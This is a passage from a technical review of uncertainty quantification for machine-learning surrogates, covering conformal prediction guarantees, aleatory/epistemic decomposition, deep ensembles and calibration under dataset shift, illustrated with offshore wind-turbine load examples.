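*Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate* (2026) reports valid conformal intervals for an inaccurate surrogate, which predicts the properties of a particle accelerator's beam. For one of the beam's two bunches, the predicted peak current is typically only 0.43 of the simulated value. The intervals still covered between 89.5% and 90.9% of the test cases. With a constant error bar, the simulated current could be anywhere from about a fifth of the prediction to five times it. An error bar that varied with the input reduced this factor from 4.95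 to a median of 2.34. A reviewer would probably still prefer that the team fix the surrogate.

The guarantee also holds if $u(x)$ is pure noise, though the intervals are then wider than necessary. So correct coverage is no evidence that an ensemble's disagreement or a dropout variance is related to the size of the model's errors. The team has to test that separately by checking whether errors tend to be larger where the intervals are wider.

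### Coverage on average and coverage where it matters

The 90% is an average over two things, one of which is the choice of calibration cases. With any particular set, the true coverage is somewhat above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give its exact distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), which applies the method to networks that predict whole fields of values in physics simulations, reports 89.11% coverage with 200 calibration cases and attributes the shortfall to this variation.

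A team can reduce the risk of low coverage by using a higher calibration score as the cutoff. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how to choose the score's rank so that coverage reaches the target with high probability. With 99 independent calibration cases, the 90th smallest score gives a true coverage of at least 90% only about 54% of the time. Using the 95th smallest raises this to about 97% but widens the interval.

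The other average, over the inputs, is more troubling. Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary seas, where the interval covers 95% of the loads, and 10% are storms, where it covers 45%. Then

$$0.9\times 0.95 + 0.1\times 0.45 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds exactly, even though the interval misses more than half of the storm loads, which the tower has to survive. Statisticians call coverage averaged over all inputs marginal coverage, and coverage at a given input conditional coverage.

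Tests of average coverage don't detect this. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared several methods of building intervals for the strength of steel under repeated loading, with a target coverage of 90%. Standard split conformal prediction reached 91.8% coverage with an average width of 98 megapascals, and a version that calibrated groups of cases separately reached 93.0% with 107 megapascals. The study finds that four of the methods are defensible on average coverage alone, and that their ranking by this measure is uninformative. The differences that matter appear only when coverage is examined under different conditions. Averages can also hide failures across outputs. The method in the neural-operator study guarantees coverage at each point of a field, but not at all points together. If a tower surrogate gave independent 90% intervals at 20 heights,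 all 20 would contain the true values only 12% of the time.

An engineer who can name the groups in advance can simply split the calibration cases into ordinary seas and storms and compute a separate $\hat q$ for each. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that coverage then reaches 90% in both groups. But the storm group needs its own calibration cases, and with fewer than nine its interval is infinite. The storm group may also contain moderate and extreme storms with quite different errors, and the guarantee is again only an average over them.

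Making the groups ever smaller does not lead to a guarantee for every input. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method with 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must return infinitely wide intervals at least 90% of the time. This is because an exact combination of wind and waves practically never occurs twice. If a turbine's load jumped to an enormous value at a wind speed of exactly 11.37 m/s and a wave height of exactly 4.82 metres, and nowhere else, its data would look the same as an ordinary turbine's. A method that guarantees coverage at every point for every possible turbine has to allow for such a jump, however large.

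No engineer believes that towers behave like this, so it is sensible to assume that the load changes smoothly. But the coverage then depends on how smooth the load really is, and conformal prediction was attractive mainly because it avoided such assumptions.

In practice, conditional coverage is likely to fail where training data are scarce. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) finds that standard conformal intervals are misleadingly narrow in such regions, even though average coverage is valid. It adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the score, which widens the intervals there. It seems sensible to use another method to determine where intervals should be wider and conformal prediction to set the overall scale. But in regions without calibration data, the extra width is untested and may be too small.

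### When the conditions of use are different

Engineers often spread their simulations evenly over a range of conditions, but the weather at a site is concentrated in part of that range. For example, half of the calibration cases might be storms when storms make up only 10% of the weather. The calibration cases are then not exchangeable with the conditions the turbine will operate in, but the engineer knows how the two differ.

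Weighted conformal prediction uses this knowledge by giving each calibration score a weight equal to how common its input is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Here the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a storm and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for an ordinary sea. The new case also gets a weight, attached to an infinite score, and the engineer goes up the sorted list of scores until the weights add up to 90% of the total. This restores the full guarantee for the new mix of weather, provided the weights are correct and the relation between conditions and load has not changed. Weights estimated from a few months of records will be rough, and no choice of weights can make up for a calibration set that contains no 10-metre waves.

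When the engineer doesn't know the new mix exactly, *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers coverage for every shift in a family chosen in advance. The family might contain every change in the proportions of five specified wave-height bands. A larger family requires more calibration data.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) allows the data distribution to change arbitrarily, but the guaranteed coverage falls by a penalty. The engineer fixes the weights of the calibration cases beforehand, for instance to favour recent measurements over old ones. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distance between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.02 for every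 case, coverage is at least 86% instead of 90%, but if it is 0.5, the bound is useless. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a bound of the same general form, 90% minus a penalty, for standard split conformal prediction without reweighting.

The neural-operator study also suggests adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Over a long run, coverage settles at the target even when conditions keep changing. The method works for a turbine whose strain gauges measure the load soon after each prediction, but a team approving a tower before construction has no such measurements with which to adjust the interval.

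Each version needs some information in advance:

| Version | Coverage, for a 90% target | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90% on average | New cases exchangeable with the calibration cases |
| Separate calibration by group | 90% in each group | The groups, and enough calibration cases in each |
| Weighted by input | 90% on average in the new conditions | The relative frequency of each input, and an unchanged relation between input and load |
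| Chosen family of shifts | 90% for every shift in the family | A family that contains the real shift |
| Fixed weights | 90% minus a penalty | A limit on how different the new cases are |
| Adaptive | 90% over a long run | The true load soon after each prediction |

For a storm worse than any on record, the team has at most one piece of this information, the storm's group, and that group has no calibration cases.

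### Does a recalibrated interval meet the framework requirements?

PCMM and NASA's standard both call for a team to identify its sources of uncertainty, quantify and classify them, and propagate them to the result. Suppose variance scaling doubles the width of a surrogate's interval. The factor of 2 corrects the size of the total error bar on data like the calibration set, but it doesn't show whether the missing uncertainty came from too few simulations, poor training or the design of the network. The team has not identified or classified any sources, and it has not propagated any uncertainty because it measured the error directly at the output. If the team had nothing else to show, a strict assessor could not give the interval level 1 for uncertainty on either scale, since both scales begin with identifying sources.

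The width of a conformal interval does not separate epistemic uncertainty from other kinds either. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) extracts an epistemic component, but it uses additional information about the model, namely how the model would change if it were trained on the test point with each possible answer.

Ignoring the sources of uncertainty has one advantage. NASA's upper levels require a team to propagate all known sources, whereas calibration errors also include the effects of sources nobody has thought of, as long as these act on the calibration data. If the calibration cases are simulations, the interval leaves out errors in the simulation itself, such as a fault in the wave forces. If they are loads measured on real towers, the interval covers that fault and any other model-form error under the measured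 conditions. An assessor could reasonably count these measurements towards validation. However, few teams will have 99 independent measurements of tower loads, and fewer still will have them from severe storms.

Intervals can also be harder to use in later calculations than distributions, because they contain less information. Suppose a designer adds two loads, each with a valid 90% interval. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a range that is only guaranteed to contain the total load at least 80% of the time, since each interval can miss 10% of the time. To get a stronger guarantee, the designer has to know how the two errors are related.

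A defender of conformal prediction can reply that some decisions need only a valid estimate of total uncertainty. For example, a controller might reduce a turbine's power whenever the upper limit of the predicted load exceeds a threshold. It makes this choice thousands of times a year, mostly in familiar weather, and the operator cares about how often the load exceeds the predicted limit. Knowing whether the uncertainty comes from gusts or from the network's weights would not change what the controller does. A conformal interval also satisfies NASA's reporting rule, and the team's description of how it obtained the interval is easier to check than a prior over a million weights.

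The reply holds for repeated decisions where an occasional miss is acceptable and the calibration data match the conditions of use. It doesn't carry over to certifying the tower, where a single storm may matter more than thousands of ordinary days. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) acknowledges that decision makers may want forms of uncertainty that a chosen framework does not provide. If the interval for the worst storm is too wide to approve the design, the team has to choose between running more simulations, testing a model in a wave tank and strengthening the tower, and the interval's width doesn't help it choose.

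## Can these methods separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty?

To choose between running more simulations and strengthening the tower, the team has to know how much the interval could narrow with more data. From level 2 up, both PCMM and NASA's standard require a team to distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout each give several predictions for the same input, which the team can use to try to separate the two.

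For a load, the usual split is the one described for ensembles, with the average variance as the aleatoric part and the disagreement between means as the epistemic part. For classifiers, the most common split uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. If $M$ members predict the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

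$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, is the amount by which the entropy of the average exceeds the average entropy. It is zero when all members agree. Suppose two networks estimate the chance that a blade is cracked:

| Members' estimates | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
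|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the first row, the two networks assign fairly high probabilities to opposite answers, so more training examples of such signals might resolve the disagreement. In the second row, both networks predict that such signals come from cracked and intact blades equally often. More examples won't reduce that uncertainty, but a better sensor might.

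With two classes, the formula's total uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit, so the larger one part is, the smaller the other can be. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that an input with the maximum aleatoric uncertainty must have an epistemic uncertainty of zero. A signal can be both very noisy and unlike anything in the training data, but the formula can't give it a high value for both. The variance split for loads has no such upper limit.

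### Do the two parts behave as their names suggest?

Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on an artificial curve whose noise grows with the input. The training inputs ran from 0 to 10, and the test inputs went up to 15. Beyond 10, the noise estimate from an ensemble of five networks stayed constant, although the true noise kept growing. Monte Carlo dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty on the training data itself. Ensembles did best overall, but their estimates of epistemic uncertainty outside the training range depended on which of two loss functions they were trained with.

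They also tested the methods on photographs of facial expressions, where a variational method called Flipout estimated zero epistemic uncertainty for every example they examined. They suspect the cause is Flipout's technique for making training less random. But they had also disabled the prior, so nothing in training favored keeping the network's weights uncertain, which seems at least as likely a cause.

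In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to 12 methods and computed the rank correlation between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. Sorting the images by either part would therefore give nearly the same list.

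Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They reached a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing two unrelated methods: the entropy of an ordinary classifier for the aleatoric part, and the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images for the epistemic part. However, they had tuned the distance measure on the same kind of corrupted images they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

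De Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test. Storms are both gustier and rarer than ordinary weather, so good estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty *should* rise together. They instead changed one kind at a time. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should change only epistemic uncertainty, and shuffling a share of the labels should change only aleatoric uncertainty. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the resulting loss of accuracy. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the strength of the correlation was as follows:

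| Estimate | When the amount of data changes | When the label noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

So the epistemic estimate behaved almost exactly as intended, while the aleatoric estimate responded to both changes. On CIFAR-10, aleatoric estimates rose with more training data for every method, although the photographs were no more ambiguous. An engineer who treated the aleatoric estimate as the uncertainty that more data can't reduce would be relying on a number that changes with the amount of data.

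These are correlations between averages over whole data sets, so they don't show that the split is right for a given image or that either part has the right size. The good result also depended on training from scratch. When De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. They suggest that pretraining may explain why Mucsányi and colleagues got different results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Pretraining can't explain the high correlations between the two estimates in general, since the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and their estimates were mostly even more correlated.

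The most relevant test for surrogates is a regression benchmark by Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets but generated the outputs themselves, from random functions with known noise. Because they knew the distribution those functions came from, they could work out which functions remained plausible after seeing the training data, and how uncertain a learner ought to be. Their correct epistemic uncertainty at an input $x$ has two terms:

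$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}} + \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-\hat y(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{error of the deployed prediction } \hat y}$$

Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate matched the first term better than the sum of both terms. This agrees with the algebra for ensembles, in which disagreement between members leaves out any error they share.

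The two estimates were less entangled here than in the image experiments. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42, and the corresponding estimates had similar correlations of 0.36 for deep ensembles and 0.50 for Monte Carlo dropout. This is encouraging for surrogates, but an engineer who wants to propagate the two parts separately needs their sizes as well as their order, and rank correlation tests only the order. An ensemble whose epistemic estimates were all ten times too small would get the same score.

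### Can a network learn to report what it doesn't know?

Some networks output both kinds of uncertainty directly. Such a network returns a distribution over the chance that the blade is cracked, rather than a single value. The distribution should be narrow around 0.5 if the network has learned that the signal is ambiguous, and spread out if it has learned nothing about such signals. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) applies this idea to numerical outputs and reports a toy experiment that suggests the method can separate the two kinds.

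According to Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, the usual way of training such networks gives them no reason to be honest. The training data contain outcomes (cracked = 1, intact = 0) and never the chance itself. Let $Q$ be the network's distribution over the chance $\theta$. If the loss is the squared error averaged over $Q$, then for an outcome $y$ it equals

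$$\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[(\theta-y)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[\theta]-y\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

The second term penalises any spread in $Q$, so the best $Q$ has no spread, however much data there is. If 3 out of 10 blades crack, the network does best by reporting a crack probability of exactly 0.3 with complete certainty.

The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, but someone has to choose its strength. Bengs and colleagues simulated 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and found the distribution that minimised the penalised loss. Its entropy could range from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance). For the same amount of evidence, the entropy was 0 with a penalty strength of 0.00001, 1.6 with 0.1, and 4.9 with 10.

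Changing the loss function won't easily fix this. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extends the negative result to broad classes of losses, including the one in *Deep Evidential Regression*. The two rows of the blade example show why. Someone who believes the chance of a crack is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, expects half of such blades to be cracked. So does someone who is sure the chance is 0.5. For any given report, a loss that scores one outcome at a time therefore has the same expected value under both beliefs, so it can't reward each person for reporting their own.

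The theorems cover networks that learn to output their epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss, but not deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks or dropout, which estimate it from variation in the weights. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which leads back to the problem of choosing one.

The difficulty also eases when the same input has several observed outcomes. If two blades have the same unknown chance, the first person expects them to be in the same state 82% of the time, and the second expects 50%. A team with repeated runs for each wind condition, like those of Bellini and colleagues, can therefore estimate the noise directly without relying on the network to infer it.

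### Two proposed repairs

JUCAL, a method by Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, recalibrates an ensemble of classifiers with two constants where temperature scaling uses one. A single constant can't help if the ensemble overstates the noise and understates its own ignorance, because it moves both in the same direction. With $f_m(x)$ for the raw scores of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ for their average, JUCAL predicts

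$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2 f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ makes every member more or less confident, and $c_2$ widens or narrows the differences between members. The engineer chooses the pair that gives the held-back labels the highest probability. In tests on text classification, JUCAL reduced the negative log-likelihood (a measure of error in the probabilities) by up to 15%, and the number of classes needed to reach a given coverage by up to 20%. An ensemble of five networks with JUCAL could outperform an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling.

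These results show that the total uncertainty improved, but they are weaker evidence about how it divides into aleatory and epistemic parts, because the fit scores only the average prediction. Setting $c_2$ to 0.5 moves the members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The epistemic part falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits, but the average stays at 0.5, so both settings get the same score whatever that input's label is. The data determine $c_1$ and $c_2$ only because the same pair must be used for all inputs.

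There is some direct support for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with these methods. Heiss and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles trained on a tenth of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. With more data, the epistemic estimate was lower on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no systematic trend. JUCAL handles only classification, but Heiss and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Azizi and colleagues that uses two constants for regression.

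Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a single probability distribution can't fully express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 from a complete deck, but someone who doesn't know which cards are in the deck has no basis for that number. They therefore propose networks that return a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions.

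*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), for example, develops the random-set neural network, which can assign belief to groups of classes as well as to single classes. If the network assigns 0.5 to "intact", 0.2 to "cracked" and 0.3 to "intact or cracked", the probability of a crack is between 0.2 and 0.5. The width of that interval, 0.3, expresses the epistemic uncertainty.

Manchingal and colleagues report that four set-valued networks recognised unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles and Bayesian networks did on CIFAR-10, and had a better combination of accuracy and calibration error. The comparison was made by people who develop these methods, and it covers image classification. Neither measure shows whether the sets have the right width. The networks also learn from one observed class per image, so a reviewer should ask what, apart from the designers' settings, makes a set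 wide or narrow.

### Does the split belong to the turbine or to the model?

Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and its inputs. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month. If the only inputs are price and floor area, houses with identical inputs have different outcomes, and the difference counts as noise. Adding the location explains much of it. Similarly, gusts are noise in a tower surrogate whose inputs are average wind and waves, but not in one that receives the whole wind record.

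Even with the model fixed, researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose a surrogate has no training data for 10-metre waves but predicts 100 meganewton-metres there, which happens to be exactly right. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if defined as the prediction's distance from the truth, but large if defined as the range of functions that the data leave plausible. Wizgall and colleagues prefer a definition that includes both the range and the prediction's error, since neither a lucky guess nor a narrow spread around a bad prediction should count as knowledge. Their "truth", however, depends on the distribution of functions they started from. Bengs and colleagues hold that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth.

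Others keep the distinction because it helps people decide what to do. In an example from de Jong and colleagues, a person can identify an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, but if the object is hidden from the camera, someone needs to take a new picture. They want users to define "aleatory" and "epistemic" for each application. Mucsányi and colleagues would go further and replace the two categories with specific tasks, each with its own estimator.

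For a credibility assessment, it seems enough to define the labels relative to a stated model and decision. "Aleatory" can mean uncertainty that the project will not try to reduce, as long as the team records which inputs it left out and why. For example, a team can label gusts aleatory when approving a tower but epistemic for a controller that measures the incoming wind.

### Classifying the sources first

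Engineers usually don't have to split the output, because they classify each source of uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic before propagating it. A common procedure uses two loops. In the outer loop, the team picks a value for each epistemic quantity, such as a drag coefficient from an interval that experts have agreed on. In the inner loop, it holds those values fixed and simulates many gust patterns. Each outer pass gives one probability that the load exceeds the limit, so the result is a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 7%. Because the drag coefficient is given only as an interval, the team doesn't have to invent a distribution for how likely each value is.

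The engineers keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate from the start, whereas a machine-learning method starts with the combined predictions and infers the sources of uncertainty from their pattern. The engineers' approach depends on correctly labelling each source as aleatory or epistemic, and it takes a lot of computation. Testing 20 drag coefficients with 1,000 gust patterns each requires 20,000 runs, which is infeasible if a run takes a day.

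A surrogate makes this computationally feasible, provided the drag coefficient is one of its inputs. The team can then treat the choice of ensemble member as another epistemic quantity in the outer loop. With 20 drag coefficients and five members, the team gets 100 probabilities and can see how much of their range comes from the drag coefficient and how much from the randomness of the network's training.

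The inner loop needs more care if the surrogate's inputs describe only the average wind and waves. The team then has to draw the effect of gusts from the network's variance output, which can also contain the network's systematic errors. The team should compare that variance with the spread of repeated simulations at the same inputs. If the two agree, an assessor has good reason to accept the classification of these sources at level 2.

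## What happens to the estimates when the inputs shift?

Repeated simulations can confirm a network's estimate of the noise only in conditions the team has simulated. A reviewer will also ask about conditions that differ from the training data, such as higher waves or an unusual mix of wind and swell. Most evidence on this comes from image classifiers, because researchers can easily blur a test picture or add noise to it by a controlled amount.

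### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison they knew of that tested uncertainty estimates on shifted inputs. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, two collections of photographs, news articles and 37 million records of online adverts, then changed the test inputs in steps. They corrupted the photographs in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five intensities each. In the advert records, they replaced a growing share of the category entries with random ones.

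The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
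| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data and mild shifts, but fell behind ensembles and dropout on stronger ones. Deep ensembles did best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Mean-field variational inference did best on digit images but was hard to get working on larger problems.

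Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles did well only because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the single networks, but this did not improve them under medium or heavy corruption. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Abe and colleagues that one wide network performs much like an ensemble, although they quadrupled their network's width and compared it with an ensemble of only four networks.

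Of these data sets, the adverts are the most like an engineer's data, because each input is a row of a table. On the adverts, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. The ranking of methods on photographs may therefore not hold for a tower surrogate.

### Calibration in recent tests

Deep ensembles still do best in more recent tests on CIFAR-10, but the results also show how much error remains. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on clean photographs and on photographs corrupted at the highest intensity. They measured disagreement as the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members' predictions, which has the same formula as the epistemic part of the entropy split.

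| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | Disagreement, clean | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Ensemble of four | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images. On corrupted images it was right 57.5% of the time, while its average confidence was about 78%, assuming all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Its members disagreed almost five times as much as on clean images, but this was not enough to keep the ensemble calibrated.

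BatchEnsemble is a substitute for a deep ensemble that needs fewer computing resources. Its members share one set of weights and differ only in the factors that scale them. The members hardly disagreed, and BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports better results on tabular data. For Californian house prices, BatchEnsemble came close to a deep ensemble in the probability it gave to the true values. But both methods had very little epistemic uncertainty on this ordinary test data, so there was little disagreement to reproduce.

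Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks, including several foundation models, on satellite and aerial pictures. They left each network unchanged, trained a small classifier on its output, and added artificial clouds to the test pictures. At the third of five severity levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the expected calibration error (ECE) under these clouds was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

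Ensembles helped somewhat at that severity, but they made one model's calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. This was a weak test of deep ensembles because the five members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the small classifier on top.

Replacing that classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A classifier that was less confident on every picture could produce the same pattern, since lower confidence is closer to the actual accuracy once accuracy has collapsed. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the Gaussian process detected the clouds.

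A team can't easily avoid the problem by choosing the model best calibrated on clean data. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by calibration on clean data and again under medium cloud, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.07.

Artificial clouds and blur may differ from the changes that occur in real use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used mostly natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members under shift, and starting from a foundation model also helped. They retrained the foundation models for each task, so this doesn't contradict the satellite results.

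They also found that recalibrating a single network worked better under shift if the calibration set included some unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every picture, so a change that improves calibration on shifted pictures also affects clean ones. On several data sets, calibration on clean pictures got worse.

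In an apparent exception, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that some newer image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary photographs, and that their calibration error falls as corruption increases. Suppose such a network is 70% confident and 80% accurate. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 70% while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error drops from 0.1 to zero. Underconfidence gives some protection when accuracy falls, but a lower calibration error under shift does not show that a network can detect changes in its inputs.

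### Ranking errors and flagging unfamiliar inputs

Calibration tests check whether the stated probabilities are right. A user may also want to know whether higher uncertainty goes with larger errors, and whether the network flags unfamiliar inputs. A method can succeed at one of these three and fail at another, although studies often treat them as one question.

Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, tested the ranking on networks that estimate how much a treatment changes an outcome for each person. The data were artificial, so the true effects were known. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted variance and actual error:

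| Shift | Ensemble of five | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mild | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Doyle suggests that under milder shift the ensemble's members learned nearly the same function, so their disagreement no longer tracked the error. But each row also used a different formula to generate the data, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, an ensemble that ranks errors well on one problem may rank them hardly better than chance on another.

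Doyle also used real records of twins and artificially biased which records the network trained on. Dropout variance ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between variance and error. But it barely distinguished unfamiliar people from familiar ones. The probability that an unfamiliar person had a higher variance than a familiar one was only between 0.54 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

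The flags work better for photographs. Zamyatin and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. At a confidence threshold that let through 95% of ordinary photographs, the deep ensemble let through 20% of the house numbers and a single network let through 32%.

Ovadia and colleagues ran a harder test with DNA sequences from bacteria. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

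Many proposals for using uncertainty depend on referral, in which the network handles the cases it is confident about and a person handles the rest. In the satellite study, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the images became more corrupted, because too many of the wrong predictions had high confidence.

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested a referral rule on one data set and then on another. They trained five networks to tell benign from malignant lumps. The system referred an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or if the probability of cancer was intermediate. Otherwise, it either recommended a biopsy or suggested that none was needed.

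The rule was developed on one collection and applied unchanged to 614 images from another. The ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The ensemble did react to the unfamiliar images, as the disagreement threshold, set to let half of the images through, let through only 20.5%. But the rule as a whole sent 83.7% to a radiologist.

The system was still less reliable than intended on the cases it kept. In the second collection, it recommended a biopsy for 94 images, of which 72 (76.6%) were malignant, against a target of 95%. Only 38.4% of the images in this collection were malignant, compared with 71.5% in the first. The system recommended a biopsy for 31% of the malignant images and 6% of the benign ones. If 71.5% of the images had been malignant, the same rates would have made about 93% of the recommendations correct. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the lower share of malignant images, which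 disagreement about single images does not measure.

On the study's original collection, a simpler measure, the ensemble's top probability, ranked errors better than the disagreement between its members. An engineer who wants to refer doubtful predictions should therefore compare the two measures rather than assume that disagreement works best.

### Why confidence stays too high

Post-hoc calibration fails under shift because it uses only errors from the original conditions. If an engineer fits variance scaling to errors in 2-metre waves, the result doesn't account for errors in 6-metre waves. Conformal methods for shifted data avoid this problem only when the team can supply information about the new conditions.

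Ensembles have a different problem, because their members learn from the same data and tend to extrapolate alike. Suppose five surrogates have been trained on waves of up to 6 metres, where the load is 100 meganewton-metres. They have learned that the load rises by between 9.5 and 10.5 per metre, so at 10 metres they predict between 138 and 142. If waves of that height strike the platform's deck and raise the true load to 180, the surrogates' disagreement has grown to 4, but their error is about 40. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that make predictions about items linked in a graph. On one classification and one regression problem with shifted data, ensembles of five improved little on a single network.

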